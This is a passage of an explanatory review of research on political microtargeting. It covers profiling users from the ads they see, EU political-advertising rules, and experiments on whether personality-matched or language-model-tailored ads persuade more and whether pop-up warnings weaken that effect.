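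Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, used the Australian data to test how much the ads a person sees reveal about them. They analysed 435,314 ad impressions from 891 users. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash first wrote a description of each ad. It then estimated the user's attributes from each browsing session and summarised the reasoning. Finally, it combined the session summaries into one profile of each user.

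The table compares the model's accuracy with that of two simple guessing methods. One draws answers at random in proportion to national statistics. The other always gives the most common answer among the volunteers, and its accuracy was calculated here from the demographics that Chen and colleagues published.

| Attribute (number of categories) | Model | Random draw from national statistics | Always the volunteers' most common answer |
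|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 75% | 50% | 64% |
| Age (7) | 41% | 15% | 21% |
| Income (12) | 9% | 8% | 16% |
| Education (3) | 45% | 27% | 42% |
| Employment (3) | 62% | 47% | 57% |
| Party preference (5) | 40% | 20% | 37% |

The model predicted gender and age well, with age estimates off by less than one bracket on average. Chen and colleagues describe its results for party preference as dramatically better than their baselines, but those baselines came from national figures, and the volunteers were far from typical. About 37% preferred Labor and 35% the Greens, while only 3% preferred the conservative Coalition. Anyone who guessed "Labor" every time would have done almost as well as the model. This is a demanding comparison, because an outsider wouldn't know the group's make-up, but it suggests that the ads revealed little about party preference.

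If ads reveal someone's age, people of different ages must be getting different ads, and records of this kind can expose such patterns. Chen and colleagues found, for example, that socioeconomically vulnerable groups saw more gambling ads. But the records don't show whether an advertiser chose the audience or the platform's software produced the pattern while optimizing for clicks. The study also did not measure personality.

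The same inference can help someone who wants to target people. Many ordinary extensions, such as ad blockers and coupon finders, have permission to read the pages a user visits. Chen and colleagues warn that a dishonest extension could collect the ads on those pages and use them to build a profile, avoiding the limits that platforms place on targeting by sensitive attributes. The extension Simchon and colleagues propose would hold information even more useful for targeting, since it would read the user's writing and store a personality estimate. Running both models on the user's own device would reduce the risk, as long as the estimate never left the device.

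### What European law requires platforms to disclose

If advertisers or platforms disclosed their targeting, much of this guesswork would be unnecessary. The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, requires every political ad to carry a label showing its sponsor and whether it was targeted. For online ads targeted with personal data, an accompanying notice must describe the groups targeted, the kinds of data used, the reasons for choosing the targeting criteria and any use of AI. Large platforms must also put the ads and notices in a public library.

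The regulation also restricts the targeting itself. Anyone who uses personal data to target a political ad must have collected it directly from the people concerned, with their explicit consent to its use for political advertising. Profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions, is illegal. Personality is not listed as sensitive data, so a campaign could apparently still target by personality if people had agreed to it, but it would have to disclose this.

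Researchers can ask for more than the public library contains. Under the regulation, vetted researchers, journalists and civil society groups, among others, can request targeting records free of charge, including from political parties and data firms. A broader law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep a library of all their ads and gives vetted researchers the right to request data to study systemic risks, such as risks to democracy.

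Van Drunen doubts that the new libraries will give a much finer picture of targeting. Advertisers supply most of the information, and platforms have to question it only if it is obviously wrong. If a campaign targeted people who like "Stargate" because those people tend to be introverted, it would have to disclose that criterion and explain why it was chosen, but a dishonest campaign could give a different reason. The regulation also has no procedure for vetting researchers, so a company may be able to refuse a researcher's request by disputing that they qualify.

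Audits have nevertheless found things that no analysis of wording could. After the 2024 European elections, the Belgian newspaper De Tijd worked with researchers to examine how parties had targeted their ads. According to van Drunen, the targeting data showed that the far-right party Vlaams Belang had systematically excluded people interested in African countries or Turkish football clubs.

Since then, the largest platforms have stopped carrying political ads in the EU. Meta announced in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) that it would stop in October 2025 because of the regulation's "unworkable requirements". Google withdrew as well, according to Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026). The EU's library of online political ads opened only as a voluntary pilot in October 2026, according to The Brussels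 Times's *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). None of these rules covers ads shown only in the UK, where the 1,552 ads in the team's collection ran.

Some political ads still get past the bans. Who Targets Me found a few hundred on Meta's platforms that mentioned German parties before the 2026 election in Saxony-Anhalt, though few came from official campaigns and the ads reached few people. Advertisers who don't declare an ad as political are unlikely to supply a notice about its targeting. Software that analyses text could help find such ads, since recognising that an ad is about politics is much easier than recognising that someone tailored it to a reader's personality.

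## Experiments on whether matched advertisements persuade and whether warnings help

A warning about a tailored ad is worth showing only if tailoring makes the ad more persuasive and the warning weakens that effect. People might also learn to spot such ads without software. To test whether they can, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues used ten beauty ads from Matz and colleagues, five aimed at extraverts ("Love the spotlight") and five at introverts ("Beauty isn't always about being on show").

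In the first of two experiments, 284 women in the UK judged whether each ad targeted their own personality type. About half had first filled in an eight-item extraversion questionnaire and learned how extraverted they were compared with other people. The rest had answered unrelated questions about technology. The first group judged 90% of the ads correctly and the second 64%, while guessing would give 50%. A second experiment, with 544 participants, left out the feedback. Women who filled in the extraversion questionnaire judged 83% of the ads correctly. Those who read a description of extraversion reached 72%, hardly better than the 70% of those who read about an unrelated trait. Participants evidently recognised targeted ads better after thinking about their own personality, and merely knowing which trait the advertiser had in mind was not enough.

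The 26-point gain in the first experiment probably overstates what people learned. The questionnaire was also the basis for marking answers, with anyone above the 50th percentile classed as an extravert. A woman at the 55th percentile might reasonably consider herself an introvert and be marked wrong, unless she had just read feedback calling her an extravert. Consistent with this, the questionnaire without feedback did not help moderately extraverted women. Neither experiment measured persuasion, and someone can recognise that a slogan is meant for her and still like it.

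### Whether a closer match makes an ad more persuasive

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky measured persuasion in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. In two studies, with 440 and 804 people in the UK, participants rated the persuasiveness of ten real political ads on a five-point scale and answered the openness questions of the BFI-2. Ratings were 0.07 points lower in the first study and 0.08 points lower in the second for each standard deviation of difference between an ad's openness score and the participant's own.

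The ads' openness scores came from Model 2, so these studies also test the model indirectly. If the scores had been random, a close match would not have predicted higher ratings. But with only ten ads, the result could depend on what the ads were about. If the high-scoring ads promoted causes that open people support, those people would rate them highly whatever the style. The margins of error are narrow (about 0.02 either way) because there were tens of thousands of ratings, but they don't account for the small number of ads.

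The team's other two studies deal with this problem better. They used the paired versions by GPT-3 and ChatGPT and showed each participant one randomly chosen version of each ad. In an example from Lewandowsky and colleagues, an appeal for worldwide access to vaccines uses the phrase "experience the extraordinary" for open readers and "take the traditional approach" for the others. Both versions promote the same cause, so a preference for one of them must come from how the ad makes its case. The effect shrank to −0.01 for GPT-3, which was not statistically significant, and −0.03 for ChatGPT. Either the rewritten versions differed less in tone than real ads do, or part of the original effect came from the causes.

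In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, cognitive scientist Tom Stafford replotted the team's data and objected to the phrase "manipulation machine", which the team's paper uses for the combination of personality inference and AI-written ads. People differed enormously in how persuasive they found the ads in general. Persuasiveness varied less from ad to ad, but still far more than it did between matched and mismatched ads. Stafford concludes that a campaign would gain more by finding ads that work on everybody than by matching ads to personality. Finding those ads requires testing, because campaign professionals are no better than the public at guessing which ads will persuade.

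The paper had already acknowledged that its effects were small, but it pointed to a simulation in which matched ads persuaded 2,490 extra people in every 100,000. That number is roughly what the regression implies. A typical mismatch between ad and reader is about one standard deviation, which lowers the ad's rating by 0.08 points. Individual ratings in the team's later studies had a standard deviation of about 1.26, so the drop is 6% of a standard deviation. Near the middle of a bell curve, a shift of that size moves about 2.5% of people past any given threshold. The calculation is sound, but it counts someone whose rating rises from 2.97 to 3.05 as persuaded.

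Stafford and the team therefore agree about the size of the effect but disagree about whether it matters. The differences between people are irrelevant, since a campaign can't change who the voters are. The differences between ads are a better argument, although a campaign could choose its best ad and then tailor it too. The team's studies didn't compare a tailored message with a good message for everyone, so they don't show whether tailoring the best ad would add anything.

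### Tailored messages against good generic ones

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, compared tailored messages with mistailored and generic ones. Participants reported up to nine demographic and political attributes, and GPT-4 immediately wrote each of them a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some received a message tailored to their real attributes, some received one tailored to false attributes, and others received the most persuasive message GPT-4 could write without knowing anything about the reader. Compared with a control group, support for the position rose by 4.83 percentage points with correct tailoring, 3.12 with false tailoring and 6.20 with the generic message. The effect of correct tailoring did not differ significantly from either of the other two.

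On one of the issues, support for NATO, tailoring appeared to help or hurt depending on the comparison. Correctly tailored messages scored 4.7 points higher than falsely tailored ones but 2.8 points lower than the generic message, and both differences were significant. Simchon's team compared well-matched ads with poorly matched ones, which is like comparing correct with false tailoring. Part of the advantage they found may therefore come from mismatched ads being less persuasive than a generic ad. A campaign that now sends everyone the same good ad would gain less from tailoring than the matching effect suggests.

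In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 3,700 Americans on immigration or school teaching before and after GPT-4 argued the opposite side. Participants generally moved 2.5 to 4 percentage points away from their earlier views. A message tailored to the person's demographics and politics was not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and neither was a six-turn conversation.

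These two experiments differ from those of Simchon's team in ways that could explain the different results. GPT-4 tailored its messages to attributes such as age, religion and party, without personality scores. The experiments also measured opinions on an issue, which are harder to shift than ratings of an ad. People can find an ad persuasive without changing their minds. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* cites a meta-analysis in which self-reported persuasion correlated only moderately (0.41) with attitudes or intentions.

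The results also conflict less than they appear to. On a scale from 1 to 5, a fall of 0.08 is 2% of the range, and ChatGPT's 0.03 is less than 1%. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 percentage points or more, so they would probably have missed a benefit from demographic tailoring as small as the one from ChatGPT's tailoring to openness.

Results from 2026 are still mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two experiments. Falsely personalised messages did worst in both, while correctly personalised ones beat generic ones in only one. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) is closer to the work of Simchon's team because it used the Big Five. Ninety participants evaluated messages that language models had written with or without personality information, and the information did not improve ratings of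 individual messages. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which personalisation had a small effect on political persuasion compared with the effects of model size, training and rhetorical strategy.

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues tested the question with live advertising instead of surveys. They had language models write ads for a travel article, some for a general audience and some for men, women, young adults or older adults, and ran them on Meta's platforms in the UK. Personalised ads did not consistently get more likes, comments or shares. Among older adults, 14% responded to the ad written in a style meant for them and 19% to the generic ad. Meta's software chose who saw each ad, a weakness the beauty campaign also had.

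Still, when the researchers asked 800 people which ads they preferred, men, women and young adults all favoured the generic ad, which did no better than the others when it ran. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour in experiments with charity chatbots, where the bot's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations. Ratings of persuasiveness, the outcome in all of the team's studies, may therefore be weak evidence of what people would do.

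El Fraihi and colleagues also found that an ad's wording alone changed which people Meta's software showed it to. With no instructions about the audience, 62.7% of the people who saw an ad without text were men. The share fell to 54.4% when the ad's language was tailored to women. This matters for detecting microtargeting because it supports the suspicion that an ad can match its readers without the advertiser having selected them.

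### The pop-up experiments

Carrella and colleagues tested whether a warning removes the advantage of a matched ad. After an inconclusive pilot, they ran three studies with people whose openness scores were in the top or bottom 30%, because it was clear which ads would match them. Each participant rated 15 real political ads, shown without pictures or the advertiser's name. Ten ads matched the participant's openness and five did not. Five of the matched ads, chosen at random, appeared with a pop-up warning that stayed until the participant closed it.

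In the first study, the pop-up also explained psychological microtargeting and its dangers. After that study, the team moved the explanation to the instructions, added a comprehension check and told participants that a browser extension had compared the ad's text with their answers to an earlier personality questionnaire. The shorter pop-up said that the ad "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that microtargeting was the likely reason. The team also dropped ads giving government advice, such as on Covid-19 measures, so that no warning would cast doubt on sound science. Study 2b repeated Study 2a with people who had never taken part in the team's experiments.

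The table shows the mean ratings on the five-point scale and the regression estimates, which differ slightly from the gaps between the means.

| | Study 1 (666 people) | Study 2a (432) | Study 2b (669) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, mismatched ads | 2.47 | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Mean rating, matched ads with pop-up | 2.66 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Mean rating, matched ads without pop-up | 2.68 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
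| Advantage of matched over mismatched ads (95% interval) | 0.215 (0.061 to 0.369) | 0.149 (0.011 to 0.287) | 0.171 (0.014 to 0.328) |
| Effect of the pop-up (95% interval) | −0.026 (−0.097 to 0.044) | −0.033 (−0.106 to 0.039) | −0.063 (−0.126 to −0.001) |

Matched ads had an advantage in all three studies, and the pop-up reduced it by about 12%, 22% and 37%. Only the 37% reduction was statistically significant, and only barely. As in the team's earlier work, the studies compared matched ads with ads that suited the opposite kind of person, so the advantage over a neutral ad may be smaller.

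The studies did not consistently support the finer prediction that ratings fall steadily as the match gets worse. Among matched ads, a closer fit was associated with higher ratings only in Study 2a. Among mismatched ads, a worse fit was associated with clearly lower ratings in Study 1, but this pattern was uncertain in Study 2b.

### Whether the pop-up's effect is practically zero

Carrella and colleagues conclude from an equivalence test that the pop-up had no meaningful impact. An equivalence test checks whether an estimate's 90% confidence interval fits inside a range around zero where effects count as negligible. They used their software's default range of ±0.126, one tenth of the standard deviation of the ratings, and all three intervals fit inside it.

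But the default is set without regard to the size of the targeting advantage. A reduction of 0.126 would remove 59% of the advantage in Study 1, 85% in Study 2a and 74% in Study 2b. A warning that removed more than half of the benefit of microtargeting could therefore count as practically useless. The team's statistical power calculation has the same problem. They calculated that the studies had at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% drop in the ratings of matched ads, but a drop that large would remove between 63% and 92% of the advantage. The studies had a much lower chance of detecting the effect of a pop-up that removed a third of the advantage.

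The standard is also hard to reconcile with the team's earlier argument that small effects matter at scale. If an effect of 0.08 points amounts to roughly 2,500 people in every 100,000, the pop-up's effect of 0.063 in Study 2b would move roughly 2,000 back below the midpoint. An effect of that size justifies some interest in warnings if the slightly larger one justifies concern about microtargeting.

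The pop-up's effect is clearer when the three studies are averaged, with more weight on the more precise estimates. Its average effect is about −0.04, with a 95% interval from just below zero to −0.08, compared with an average advantage of about 0.18. This suggests that the pop-up removed about a quarter of the advantage, and perhaps as much as half. Carrella and colleagues did not do this calculation, and it treats the studies as independent even though they drew on the same pool of ads. The data are good evidence for the claim in the paper's title that the warning did not eliminate the advantage, but they do not show that the warning was useless.

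Even a modest effect might not be specific to microtargeting, because no mismatched ad carried a pop-up. Any box that covers an ad and has to be clicked away might slightly lower the ad's rating. For the same reason, the studies can't support the suggestion by Carrella and colleagues that targeting a personality trait makes people resistant to warnings. That would require evidence that the same warning worked better on mismatched ads.

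### Why the warning may have done so little

Carrella and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the experiment made microtargeting seem harmless. Their case for warnings rested partly on earlier research in which ads became less effective once people learned that advertisers had used information from other websites or inferred it without asking. In the pop-up studies, participants knew the information came from questionnaires they had filled in on the same survey platform. A warning that an advertiser had worked out someone's personality from their private browsing might provoke a stronger reaction.

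People also tend to accept personalised content more readily than the data collection behind it, so they may have ignored a warning about content they liked. Some may have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the ad was right for them. Warnings are weak in other areas too, as people often continue to rely on information after accepting that it was false.

The ratings may not have captured all of the warnings' benefit. Participants rated statements such as "Overall, I like this ad", and someone can like an ad but still decide not to trust the advertiser. Carrella and colleagues suggest that warnings might reduce clicking and sharing, or increase public support for regulation, but they did not measure any of these effects.

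The design could also have hidden some of the pop-up's effect. Every participant saw matched ads both with and without the pop-up, and the instructions said that some targeted ads would appear without a warning. People who became more suspicious after the first few pop-ups may have also marked down matched ads without one, which would shrink the difference between the two. The pilot avoided this by showing pop-ups to only one of two groups, but it had just a 25% chance of detecting an effect of the size the team was looking for.

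These experiments also left out conditions that a working browser extension would face. The team measured participants' openness with the BFI-2 rather than inferring it from their comments or reading, and included only people with high or low scores. Nobody has tested the full sequence, in which software infers a person's traits, picks out suspicious ads and warns about them, with errors carrying over from each step to the next. Nor has anyone tested how people respond to warnings after many false alarms.

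Carrella and colleagues planned studies of other traits, such as extraversion, and other kinds of ads, such as those for beauty products. They also proposed testing pop-ups that mention language models, and combining pop-ups with the self-reflection exercise that had helped women recognise ads aimed at them. None of this work appears to have been published by early December 2026. A test of the combination would be especially informative if it measured recognition and persuasion in the same people, because it could show whether those who spot a tailored ad are less persuaded by it.
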